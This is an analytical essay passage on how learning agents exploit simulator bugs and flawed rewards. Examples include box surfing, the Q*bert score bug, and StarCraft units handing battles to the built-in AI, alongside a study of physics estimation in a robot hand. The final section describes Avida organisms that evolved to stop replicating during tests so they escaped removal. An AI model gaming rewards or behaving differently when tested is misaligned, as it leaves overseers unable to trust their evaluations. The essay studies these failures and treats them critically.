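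A policy that can fetch a box, climb onto it and ride it across the arena thus has little advantage when the task is to put a box in a particular place. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether their knowledge was organized in a humanlike way.

Nobody appears to have tested a trained surfer in an arena with corrected physics. The hiders learned to prevent surfing by locking every box before the seekers could move, though the error itself remained. Small teams often didn't have enough time to do this. Teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned the defence.

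### Units that leave the battlefield

In a commercial game, the learning agent shares the simulator with other software, and an exploit can involve letting that software complete the agent's task. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019) presents a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit of one army and observes only what is near that unit, while the game's own software controls the enemy.

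Jakob Foerster, one of the developers, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the units had learned to run out of the zone in which the agents controlled them. Control then went back to the computer player built into StarCraft II, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", and it fought the battle for them.

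These experiments ran without reward shaping, the extra rewards for intermediate achievements such as damaging an enemy. In the released benchmark, that setting gives 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. An untrained team that stays and fights almost always loses, so it gets little guidance on how to fight better. In a made-up example where staying wins one battle in 1,000 and leaving wins one in two, the average return is −0.998 for staying and 0 for leaving. Any gap of this kind would quickly reinforce the movements that take a unit over the boundary. The behaviour could be a fixed habit, since a policy can exploit the boundary by walking in one direction whatever it observes.

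It is less clear what software took over. Samvelyan and colleagues write that idle units in StarCraft II automatically fight back when attacked, and that they switched this off for the agents' units to limit the influence of the game's AI. They also set the enemy's computer player to the level "very difficult". *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight imitation of the benchmark, reports that removing the computer player from three of the battles changed neither the enemy units' behaviour nor the rewards. The enemy units seem to follow a single order to advance on a point and attack whatever they meet. The agents' escaped units may also have fought automatically, with no computer player directing them. That would make the hand-over less impressive, since no better player would have taken control, though the agents would have learned the same thing.

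Dharna and colleagues report that the developers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Penalizing the agents whenever it took over would also have removed the incentive to leave. The choice of fix affects whether people blame the environment or the reward, but for the learning algorithm both fixes lower the return from leaving.

Another exploit in the same benchmark came from the reward alone. Agents earned points for damaging enemy units, including their energy shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that regenerate over time by design. Instead of finishing off a weakened enemy, the agents waited for its shield to recover and then damaged it again.

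### A million points in Q*bert

The code that counts the score can also have bugs. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents to play Atari games with a simple evolution strategy, which doesn't estimate values or bootstrap. In each round, it makes 798 copies of the current network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and has each copy play one game. The new network is a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies.

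In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One of the three training runs produced a network that triggered a bug in the game, which made the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly. Over 30 test games, this network averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The networks from the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

The scores were very uneven, with a standard deviation larger than the average, and the network scored low in 22 of the 30 games. If the low scores were similar to one another, and the high ones too, then this average and standard deviation imply that the network scored nearly a million points in each of the 8 successful games and only a few thousand in each of the other 22.

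All 30 games used the same network with fixed weights and differed only in the random number of idle steps at the start, up to 30. They are one of the few tests in which researchers varied the setup for an agent that had learned to exploit a bug, though the researchers meant only to measure its score. The network received the last four frames and had no memory. It found the right sequence of positions from some starts but missed it from most, which suggests that it had no general method for triggering the bug.

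An exploit doesn't have to work reliably for the training algorithm to favor it. Each copy plays only one game per round, so a copy that triggers the bug by luck ranks at the top. The algorithm uses only the ranking, so the best copy gets about 8 percent of the weight in the average whether it wins by one point or a million. But if the copies triggered the bug as often as the final network did, in 8 games out of 30, about 210 of the 798 would do so in every round. They would take all 50 places in the average, and a copy that played well but missed the bug would have no influence.

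### Is Q*bert a case of reward tampering?

Some AI safety researchers distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the designers chose the wrong reward and the agent scores well on it, like the boat that circled a lagoon. In reward tampering, the intended reward may be fine, but the software that computes it contains a mistake or is part of the environment that the agent can affect. By this definition, the Q*bert player tampered with its reward, since the game's designers surely did not intend to award a million points for jumping between blinking platforms.

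The objection is that the player could affect the score only through the joystick. It did not overwrite the counter or change how the game awards points. On a narrower definition, which requires the agent to gain control of the channel that delivers its reward, the Q*bert case is an ordinary exploit of a bug. Even people who favour the broader definition have granted that taking over the reward channel would differ in kind from exploiting mistakes in a program, and that the agents of the time probably had too few actions to do it.

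The broader definition helps programmers work out where to look for the fault, but it reveals little about what the agent represents. The network maps four images to a joystick movement, and it would do the same if the designers had intended the million points as a bonus.

### A game made of neural networks

A simulator can be a program that people wrote or a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what happens next. Such a network is often called a world model. It can take much less computation to run than the original, and it contains errors wherever the recordings contained too little for it to learn from.

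In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of the shooting game Doom, as Dharna and colleagues recount. One network compressed each image of the game into a short list of numbers. A second, recurrent network predicted the next list from the current one and the agent's action. A very small third network, the controller, chose the actions, and an evolutionary algorithm trained it to maximize its score.

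The controller did very well in the learned game by using a method that does not work in Doom. In some runs, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing a fireball. Sometimes a fireball began to form, but the controller's movements made it disappear.

Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to the controller's access to the internal state of the predicting network. That state amounts to the complete memory of the game engine, whereas a human player sees only the screen. The controller could therefore learn which movements pushed the state towards one where the network predicted no fireballs. Such states tend to be rare in the recordings, so the network's predictions there are wrong, and a policy that relies on them fails in the real game.

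To remedy this, they made the learned game more random. The predicting network outputs a probability distribution over possible next moments, and the simulation draws from it. The experimenter can adjust the drawing so that it nearly always picks the most likely outcome or often picks less likely ones.

One reason randomness helps is that it preserves unlikely events. Suppose a monster in the real game shoots a fireball in one moment out of ten. At every moment, the most likely outcome is that it does not fire, so in a simulation that always picks the most likely outcome, monsters never shoot. Sampling outcomes according to their probabilities makes the monsters fire again.

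Randomness also makes the learned game harder to steer. If a trick needs 20 predictions in a row to come out a certain way, and each does so with probability 0.99, the trick works in 82 percent of attempts. At a probability of 0.8, it works in only about 1 percent. Sticky actions had much the same effect on the Brute's memorized sequences. A controller that dodges fireballs by watching where they are can cope with a good deal of noise, so noise favors this skill, which also works in Doom, over the trick.

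Too much randomness makes the learned game less like the real one. If the monsters fire unpredictably in all directions, dodging no longer helps. Randomness also doesn't correct the network's errors. If the network gives a wrong outcome high probability in some situation, sampling from its predictions still gives wrong results, and only recordings of that situation can fix them.

Learned simulators have become more common since 2018. Dharna and colleagues warned in 2026 that once such a model is part of the training loop, its blind spots "effectively become new laws of physics" for the agent.

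The Doom controller comes closer than the other agents to manipulating its simulator directly, because its inputs include the simulator's internal state. But the controller receives that state as a list of numbers alongside the compressed image, with nothing to identify it as the simulator's, and it learned which movements go with high scores for which numbers. It never trained in the real game, so it could not have learned that the real and simulated games differ.

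### A circuit that became a radio

In 2002, Bird and Layzell published an experiment on real hardware, which Dharna and colleagues also retell. It helps test whether exploiting errors is a sign that an agent has recognized a simulation. If exploiting errors were such a sign, we would not expect the same behaviour where there is no simulation.

Bird and Layzell wanted an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady supply of power into a regular wave. The algorithm tested each design on a physical board whose programmable switches connect components such as transistors. Bird and Layzell deliberately provided no capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the frequency of such a circuit, hoping the algorithm would find an unusual solution. Designs earned points for producing any signal, even noise, for coming close to 25,000 cycles per second, and for keeping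 a steady frequency.

One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver rather than oscillating. The tracks on the board served as an antenna, an open switch made the circuit very sensitive, and the transistors amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

The score did not reflect this because the test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signal stayed steady enough for that long. Anything that happened after the measurement had no effect on the score, as with the hopper that dives at its time limit.

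The first section proposed checking whether a behaviour would still earn reward in a simulator with correct physics. By that test, the reward is at fault here, because the circuit ran on a real board in the laboratory, where the physics could not be wrong. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless group the case with the exploits of weak environments. This is partly justified, because a designer who simulated the circuit would probably have left out the neighbouring computers. That simulation would have been less accurate than the real board, but it would have prevented the exploit.

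The evolved circuit has no observations, no memory of past trials and no policy in the usual sense, so nobody would say that it understood the experiment. The algorithm that produced it varied designs and kept the ones that scored well, and the Q*bert player was produced the same way. Such a search finds places where a simulation differs from the world or, when run in the real world, where the world differs from what the designer had in mind. The search does not distinguish between these cases, and neither kind of exploit is evidence that the resulting circuit or player does.

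### Errors and laws of nature

Descriptions of these cases often suggest intent. Dharna and colleagues title one of their accounts "Hide and Seek Playing Agents Break the Simulator" and write elsewhere that agents treat guardrails as part of the environment to be mastered. When judging such language, it helps to distinguish between knowing how the simulated world behaves, for example that a box moves along with an agent that stands on it and holds it, and knowing that this behaviour is an error.

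The box-surfing agents plausibly represent, in some form, a link between the box and getting over the wall. They bring a box to a ramp long before they ride it, in arenas they have never seen, which would be hard to do without such a link in the network.

To recognize a simulator error as an error, an agent needs something to compare the simulator with. A person who discovers a glitch in a game has a lifetime of experience with objects that don't glide about when someone stands on them. The box-surfing agents had no such experience. Boxes moved when ridden in every one of their hundreds of millions of episodes, so this was as dependable as being able to climb ramps. Representing one of these facts as a mistake would not have increased their reward.

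Like the imaginary hopper that stumbled on a contact error, the agents found their exploits largely through search. By the time surfing appeared, they had trained for about 380 million episodes of 240 steps, or some 91 billion steps. A new exploit seems to follow each repair, but the agents find it through further training, not by looking at the repaired arena and thinking of a way round it.

The anecdotes are also a selected sample. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 highlights from 90 submissions, and training runs that end in ordinary behaviour don't become anecdotes. Collections like theirs are good evidence that such exploits happen in many kinds of system, but they don't show how often.

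One case in the 2026 collection involves an agent that had human play to compare with. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained a network to imitate human players of the building game Minecraft from a very large number of videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to obtain particular items. If a player clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player has not made it. This phantom item is useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent learned to collect rewards this way, and the researchers suspected that this was why it never learned to make a real pickaxe.

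The agent had watched people play normally, but it still used the glitch. A second version, trained further on the first few minutes of human games, where players constantly make real tools, did not. Dharna and colleagues suggest that this version already made real tools often enough to reach the more valuable items that need them, so using the glitch lowered its total reward. Reward alone can therefore explain the difference between the two agents, without assuming that either recognized the phantom item as a fault in the game.

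In all these cases, the error can be seen as just part of the physics to the agent, but that is a result of how the agents were trained and need not be true of every neural network. If some arenas contained the error and others did not, a seeker could better decide whether to fetch a box or look for another way in if it knew which kind of arena it was in. It could find out by climbing onto a box and pushing, and if the box stayed put, it could remember this for the rest of the episode. It would then be estimating a property of its simulator, though it would still not need to represent either kind of arena as the wrong one. Robotics researchers have trained agents in simulators whose physics varies from episode to episode in this way, to prepare them for real hardware.

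## A robot hand that estimates the physics of its simulator

If a policy slides along the floor by exploiting an error in the simulated contact forces, a real floor won't push it the same way, and the movements it has learned may make a real robot fall. Smaller differences between the simulator and the real world also cause problems. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a walking robot, lists three reasons why policies trained in simulators often fail on hardware: the physical robot differs from its model, real ground varies considerably from simulated ground, and simulators compute contact forces and soft surfaces inaccurately.

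In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained all their networks in simulation and then ran them on a real five-fingered hand. One network estimated the cube's orientation from camera images. When they trained it without varying the look of the simulated scene, its error was 3.95 degrees on simulated images and 128.83 degrees on real ones. Random guesses would be off by about 126 degrees on average. A network trained with varied lighting, materials and camera positions had errors of 6.52 degrees on simulated images and 7.81 degrees on real ones. The first network failed because it relied on regularities that hold only in the simulator. This is similar to the failure of a policy that exploits physics errors, although the network was not a policy and its errors did not come from the simulator's physics.

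### Varying the simulator

Domain randomization trains a policy across many simulators with different properties. At the start of each episode, the software draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass and the delay between a command and the movement. The learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high average return over these simulators.

An example with invented numbers shows how this removes the gain from a single error. Suppose an exploit earns 1,000 points in simulators with a certain fault and 100 points elsewhere, while ordinary walking earns 300 points everywhere. If a share p of the simulators has the fault, the exploit earns on average

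1,000p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 900p,

which is more than 300 only if p is above 22 percent. An exploit that needs friction within 1 percent of its standard value works in about 2 percent of simulators if friction varies by up to half in either direction. It then averages 118 points, and training favours walking.

Randomization does not help with an error that all the simulators share, because p is then 1. For instance, the box-surfing seekers used a force that moved them without their pushing against the ground, and this would still have worked after moderate changes in friction or box weight.

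The calculation also assumes that the policy does the same thing in every simulator. A policy that can detect the fault can use the exploit where it works and walk elsewhere, which earns 300 + 700p on average, minus any reward lost while detecting the fault. Randomization therefore discourages blind reliance on an error, but it also rewards a policy with memory for working out which simulator it is in. Such a policy would walk on hardware without the fault.

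### Two friction values

The same incentive exists when no simulator has a fault. Suppose a robot finger earns 1 point for pushing a block so that it stops within 10 centimetres of a mark 40 centimetres away. The friction coefficient μ is 0.2 in half the simulators and 0.8 in the other half, and the robot has no sensor for it. A block that leaves the finger at speed v slides v² / (2μg), where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. To stop at the mark, the block has to leave the finger at 1.25 metres per second when μ is 0.2 and at 2.5 metres per second when μ is 0.8.

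At the slower speed, the block stops after 10 centimetres on the rough floor. At the faster speed, it slides 1.6 metres on the slippery floor. The same push sends the block four times as far on the slippery floor as on the rough one, so no single speed works on both. A policy that always uses the same speed therefore earns at most 0.5 points on average.

The robot now taps the block at 0.5 metres per second, measures how far it slides, and puts it back. If the block stayed where it stopped, its position would store the result and the robot would not need a memory. The block slides 6.4 centimetres on the slippery floor and 1.6 on the rough one, and the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. A reading of 5 centimetres raises the probability that the floor is slippery from 50 to 63 percent, and a second reading of 6 centimetres raises it to 83 percent. If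 each tap deducts 0.06 points, the results are as follows.

| Taps before the push | Chance of choosing the right speed | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 79% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 87% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.70 |

The best of these policies taps twice and then chooses its speed from the average reading. It has to keep a running total of the readings, much as the recurrent gaze agent kept a count. The learning algorithm needs no explicit information that friction exists or varies. A network that uses its memory this way earns 0.75 points instead of 0.5, so training strengthens the weights that produce this behaviour.

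### The hand and its training

A Rubik's cube is much harder to handle than a block on a floor. Ordinary software computed the moves to solve the cube, and the policy had to carry them out with the fingers, either turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. It earned reward for getting closer to the current goal, gained 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. The policy was an LSTM network with 1,024 memory units. It received noisy measurements of the fingertips and the cube along with the goal, but no information about friction, weight or any other randomized quantity.

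Akkaya and colleagues simulated the cube as 26 rigid pieces in MuJoCo, the physics engine that also runs the hopper. A real cube is slightly elastic, but they found that they could leave out springs because MuJoCo already lets rigid pieces overlap a little under force. They roughly matched the model to a real cube and randomized quantities including sizes, friction, gravity, action delays and the play in the motors to cover the remaining differences.

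Choosing the ranges by hand takes much trial and error, so the researchers automated it. Training begins in a single simulator calibrated against the real hand. The software then repeatedly picks one quantity, sets it to the edge of its current range, and tests the policy there. The range widens at that edge if the policy does well enough and narrows if it does badly. The policies that solved the cube trained for months and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

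The researchers first compared policies on a simpler task, turning a plain block to a series of up to 50 target orientations. They tested each policy in 500 simulated trials, with manually chosen ranges, and in 10 trials on the real hand.

| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
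| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but one of them nearly always failed on the real hand. With the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed an average of 26.8 flips and turns over ten real trials. It completed at least half of an official scramble in six of the trials and a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the positions of its faces. With cameras alone, the average fell to 12.8, and the hand never completed a full scramble.

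Broad training might help on hardware by teaching the policy one cautious way of moving that works everywhere, or by teaching it to adjust to the cube the hand is holding. Success on the real hand does not show which one the policy learned.

### Clearing the memory and changing the physics

Akkaya and colleagues ran trained Rubik's cube policies in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each and interfered after the 10th and 30th flips. The policies' weights stayed fixed, so any adjustment had to happen in their memory.

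Without interference, the first flip took the longest. The time per flip then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds. Part of this improvement is not due to learning, because each trial starts with the cube in a random position that may be awkward to handle.

In one test, the researchers cleared the network's memory and changed nothing else. The next flip took much longer, though less time than the first, and later flips became faster again. Failures stayed close to zero, which the researchers attributed to the cube already being well positioned in the hand. The memory therefore held information that made flips faster, but this may not have been an estimate of the physics, since the network could also use its memory to smooth noisy measurements or keep track of a movement in progress.

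In another test, Akkaya and colleagues drew new values for all the randomized quantities but kept the policy's memory and the position of the cube. Flips again took longer at first and then sped up, but this time the hand was also more likely to fail. The researchers suggest that the policy was still making movements suited to the old physics.

The timing results support this better than the failure rates do. The researchers averaged times only over trials that reached 50 flips, so every average covers the same trials. The failure rates don't come from a fixed set of trials, because trials in difficult simulators tend to end early and by the tenth flip mostly easier simulators remain. Drawing new physics brings difficult simulators back, so failures would rise and then fall again even if the policy could not adapt.

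The third test disabled a randomly chosen joint of the hand. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but never quite to the level of a policy whose hand had the broken joint from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory may have settled on a description of a working hand that later experience could not fully revise, or that the other policy may have had more time with the broken joint.

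A more specific test would copy the memory from a hand holding a large cube into one holding a small cube in the same position. If the memory contains an estimate of size, the hand with the small cube should briefly handle it as if it were larger.

### Reading the cube's size from memory

The researchers also looked for the estimate in the memory units. They recorded these units during trials and trained a small separate network to predict, from the recordings alone, whether a given physical quantity was above or below its average. They then tested this network on simulators with newly drawn values.

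At the start of a trial, its answers were close to chance. After a few seconds of handling, it was right about the cube's size more than 80 percent of the time, but about its weight only 50 to 60 percent of the time. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that weight matters less to a policy that turns the cube slowly and deliberately. Consistent with this, the block policy, which tossed its block around, had more information about weight in its memory.

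A finer version of the test divided the range of sizes into eight equal parts, so a random guess had an uncertainty of 3 bits. Within five seconds, the reading network had gained about 0.9 bits of information. The uncertainty later settled at about 2 bits, the same as narrowing eight possibilities down to four. The researchers believe the policy may need no more precision than that, but the reading network may also have missed information that was there.

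As with elapsed time, the main doubt is that a reading network might find this information in almost any recurrent network, whether or not the policy used it. A comparison among the block policies provides some evidence against this. After 4.8 seconds, the reading network classified size correctly 68 percent of the time for the policy trained on the narrowest ranges and 83 percent for one trained on much wider ranges. But if each policy was tested on sizes from its own range, the reading network had an easier task with the second policy, because extreme sizes are easier to tell apart.

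### Physics and training

Each of these results could be explained another way, but few explanations account for all of them. The policy has no input for the cube's size, but information about size builds up in its memory as the hand moves the cube. Clearing the memory slows the hand down, and when the physics changes, the hand has to adjust again. Together, these results are the strongest evidence in any of the cases so far that an agent tracks a hidden variable of its setup. The gaze agent's count was also hidden, but estimating it was that agent's task, whereas the hand was not rewarded for estimating the cube's size.

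Akkaya and colleagues call this behaviour meta-learning, or learning to learn. They use the term narrowly, to mean learning about the dynamics of the current environment rather than about the training process. The policy estimates how the cube will move, which is useful in the same way whether the cube is simulated or real. It can therefore treat the real hand as one more combination of sizes, delays and frictions.

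The rule that automatically chooses the ranges is a fact about training rather than about the simulator's physics. Doing well at the edge of a range leads to harder simulators later, so an agent that represented this rule, and was rewarded over many episodes, could keep later simulators easy by dropping the cube now. But the hand has no input that shows the ranges or the thresholds, dropping the cube immediately loses it 20 points, and the algorithm rewarded success within each episode. Nothing in the reported tests suggests that the policy represented the rule.

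### A walking robot with a built-in estimator

The hand's estimate emerged without anyone training it directly. Kumar and colleagues deliberately built such an estimate into a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. They first trained a walking policy in simulation, using 17 numbers that described each simulator's true properties, including friction, the weight and position of the load, and the strength of each motor. A network compressed these into eight numbers, which the policy took as input.

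The true values aren't available on a real hillside, so the researchers trained a second network, the adaptation module, to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands. This works because the same command produces a different movement on ice than on concrete. They trained the module with ordinary supervised learning, since the simulator provided the correct answer for every example.

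They tested the policies in simulators with a slightly wider range of properties than in training, and changed these properties every 100 steps on average.

| What the policy received besides its body sensors | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| The module's estimate of the eight numbers | 73.5% |
| Nothing, after training to cope with every simulator | 62.4% |
| An estimate of the physical properties themselves | 56.5% |
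| Nothing, after training with the eight numbers | 52.1% |

The third row shows domain randomization alone, and adding the estimator improved on it by 11 percentage points. Estimating the physical properties directly worked worse than estimating nothing. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that exact values are hard to obtain and unnecessary. Different properties can have the same effect on the robot's movements, and the policy only needs information about how to change its steps.

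The researchers tested the real robot on oil-covered plastic sheeting, with plastic over its feet, and it crossed successfully in 90 percent of runs. In one run that they analysed, two of the module's eight numbers changed when the robot began to slip. Both numbers stayed changed after the robot had recovered its normal rhythm, so they were responding to the surface and not just to the stumble.

The robot's results show that such an estimate is useful and takes very little experience to form. But they are not evidence that reinforcement learning finds one unaided, because the designers specified what to estimate and what to estimate it from. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single policy that received the recent history directly, without a separate module, and report that it walked unnaturally and performed poorly.

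### When adaptation requires a model

Two theorems address whether an agent that adapts so well must contain a model of its environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that stays close to optimal under a large set of changes to its environment. They prove that its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model, meaning which variables influence which and how strongly, and that the model is exact if the agent is optimal. The proof requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, far more than a range of frictions, and excludes some finely tuned special cases. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment, as when a doctor assesses a patient's risk, so it does not cover a hand that turns a cube. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended, and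 *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper that, judging by its title, extends it in this way. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider new goals in an unchanged environment. If an agent can achieve sequences of up to n subgoals, with a success rate at most a fraction δ below the best possible, its policy determines each transition probability P to within √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11. This theorem assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, which the hand does not, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that restriction, judging by its title. The 2025 theorem also does not establish whether the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could have the environment model described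 by either theorem without representing that anything had trained it.

### Finding what a policy depends on

The hand's designers knew which quantities to look for in its memory because they had randomized them. A researcher studying an unfamiliar policy has to find out what it depends on. Many explanation methods are meant to help, such as maps of the most influential inputs or decision trees that imitate the policy. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a way to compare them. They would plant known faults in agents and give each faulty agent, along with one explanation method, to a language model that writes code. The score would be the share of the lost performance that the model's repair restores. For comparison, the model would get no explanation method in some runs and a plain description of the fault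 in others.

The paper presents a design and predictions but no results, so it does not yet show how well any method works. It predicts that some methods will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. The scoreboard in the Sonic game is a mild example, since saliency maps highlighted it but hiding it helped the agents only a little.

Rachum and colleagues also cite an encouraging 2021 result by Olson and colleagues, who trained an agent to play Space Invaders with the pixels that showed its own ship's position hidden. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 percent after they saw counterfactual states, which are altered game situations that help show what the agent responds to. This was a single flaw, and it concerned an input, which is easier to inspect than an agent's memory.

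The faults planned for the new benchmark include a temperature sensor that reads 5 degrees too high, a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, and a traffic-light controller trained on quiet roads and then used at rush hour. A recurrent policy doesn't estimate any of these for itself. To find a quantity that it does estimate, researchers still have to vary the quantity, as the OpenAI team did, and check whether the policy's memory reflects it. This works only for quantities that someone has thought to vary.

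## Digital organisms that stop replicating when tested

Experimenters can also vary conditions without noticing. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, measured small self-copying programs in a separate test environment, and the programs evolved to stop copying themselves there. Lehman and colleagues describe this under the heading "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test". The behavior looks more like deliberate deception than any of the exploits so far.

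### Programs that copy themselves

Ofria's programs ran in Avida, a platform for experiments on evolution. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023) describes it as the most widely used of its kind. Each organism has a genome, which is a list of instructions, and a simulated processor that executes them. Some instructions copy the genome, one instruction at a time, into new memory, which becomes the offspring. Occasionally the copying puts a random instruction in place of the right one, which is a mutation. The world holds a fixed number of organisms and newborns take the places of others, so programs that copy themselves quickly tend to replace slower ones.

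Organisms can also get extra processor time, which makes them run faster. They do this by reading 32-bit binary numbers from their environment and outputting the result of certain logic operations on them, such as NOT or NAND. Researchers call these operations tasks.

These organisms evolve instead of being trained by reinforcement learning. An organism succeeds by leaving many descendants, and no algorithm estimates values or adjusts weights. But evolution corresponds to the learning algorithm, and the genome corresponds to the policy, since the genome stays the same while the organism lives. The numbers an organism reads are its observations, and the registers of its processor, which hold intermediate results, are its memory. An organism can therefore have a fixed habit, follow a cue or track a hidden variable, as a hopper can.

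### The test environment

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes an earlier Avida result, "survival of the flattest", in which slow populations whose programs tolerate mutations tend to outcompete faster but more fragile ones at high mutation rates. To study this tolerance separately from speed, Ofria tried to stop the organisms from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system removed it.

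Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that his test environment always gave the organisms the same input numbers, while their ordinary environment gave them random ones. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers, so the system did not identify them as fast replicators and did not remove them.

Ofria then drew the test's random numbers from the same distribution as those in the ordinary world. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms now did their speed-up tasks only part of the time, which let some pass the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

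### How selection produces the halt

A digital organism can stop replicating because it gets stuck. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes an Avida organism that enters an endless loop in some unfamiliar environments and so never finishes copying itself. From the outside, a program that crashes on certain input numbers looks the same as one that "plays dead".

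Selection could have produced Ofria's result in two stages. Suppose a mutation makes a program get stuck on the test's numbers. The system keeps this mutant because it removes only those that are faster than their parents. The mutant does as well as its parent in the ordinary world, where a random 32-bit number matches a given one about once in four billion times. Later, one of its descendants acquires a mutation that speeds up replication. The system would normally remove such a mutant, but this one gets stuck in the test as its ancestors did, so it passes and its descendants spread. Every later improvement in that family passes in the same way. The initial constant period fits this account, since replication can't speed up until a mutation that makes programs get stuck in the test has appeared.

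The test may even have preserved the organisms' failure to replicate in it. If the system measured parents in the same test environment, a mutant that regained the ability to replicate there would count as faster than its parent, and the system would remove it.

Randomizing the inputs showed that the organisms had been halting in response to the particular numbers they received in the test. The test environment was isolated, so it could have differed from the ordinary world in other ways too. If the organisms had been using one of these other differences, they could have gone on halting in the test. Instead, they came to do their tasks at random, which is a much less efficient way to pass.

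The evidence is an anecdote without published measurements, and Lehman and colleagues don't say which instructions made the organisms halt. Ofria's population also kept evolving after the change, so the experiment shows what selection could use, not how any one organism would respond. A direct check would take an organism that no longer evolves and swap its inputs between the two environments. If the inputs trigger the halt, the organism should stop replicating in the ordinary world when given the test's numbers, and replicate as fast as usual in the test environment when given random numbers.

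### Doing the task half the time

Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that does a task half of the time. It has a 50 percent chance of passing the test by not doing the task. If it passes, it can do the task in the ordinary world and replicate faster.

A simple model shows when doing the task only some of the time helps an organism. Suppose the task makes an organism copy itself four times as fast, and the system tests each newborn once and removes it if it does the task during the test. The organism does the task with probability p during the test and, independently, with the same probability in ordinary life. Then a share 1 − p of newborns pass, and those that pass copy themselves on average 1 + 3p times as fast as an organism that never does the task.

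| Chance of doing the task | Share that passes | Average speed of those that pass | Growth (share × speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 3.25 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0% | none pass | 0.00 |

Organisms that do the task half of the time lose half of their newborns to the test and still grow 25 percent faster than organisms that never do it. The best probability in this model is one third, which makes them grow 33 percent faster. If the task only doubled the speed, doing it some of the time would give no advantage, because the relative growth rate, (1 + p)(1 − p) for a probability p, is never more than 1. Unlike the model, Ofria's system tested only mutants. Exact copies of an organism that had passed were not tested again, so smaller speed-ups could also be an advantage.

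This behaviour doesn't depend on telling the test from the ordinary world, since the organism does the task with the same probability in both. An organism that could tell them apart would never do the task in the test and always do it outside, and its growth in the model would be 4.00. Selection produced much lower growth, which is a good sign that no usable cue remained.

The organism can use its inputs in place of a random number generator. Ortega and colleagues report that a single genome, run in eight environments with different random seeds, performed one set of logic operations in six of them, another set in one, and none in the eighth. A program like this does a task on some numbers and not on others, so when the test draws its numbers from the same distribution as the ordinary environment, whether the program does the task is effectively random.

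### An organism that counts its steps

Avida organisms can evolve more complex internal mechanisms than Ofria's case requires. Grabowski and colleagues gave each organism its own grid with a path of food through it, and some cells on the path signalled a left or right turn. Each step along the path doubled the organism's bonus in processor speed, and each step off it undid one doubling. An organism could detect the end of the path only by stepping past it, so the researchers thought the best possible strategy was to take that one wrong step and then stop.

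In one of 50 populations, an organism did better on paths with right turns, walking to the end, turning round and walking back without leaving the path. Its program adds 1 to a register at each step and leaves its walking loop after 127 steps, when the register reaches 128. Both right-turn paths on which the population had evolved had 127 steps after the third turn.

The number 128 came from the organism's own genome, not from the environment. One instruction in the loop reads its own position in the genome, which happened to be 128th, and the program uses that number as its stopping point. The organism became able to complete right-turn paths when a mutation inserted a single new instruction earlier in the genome, which shifted the reading instruction to the 128th position.

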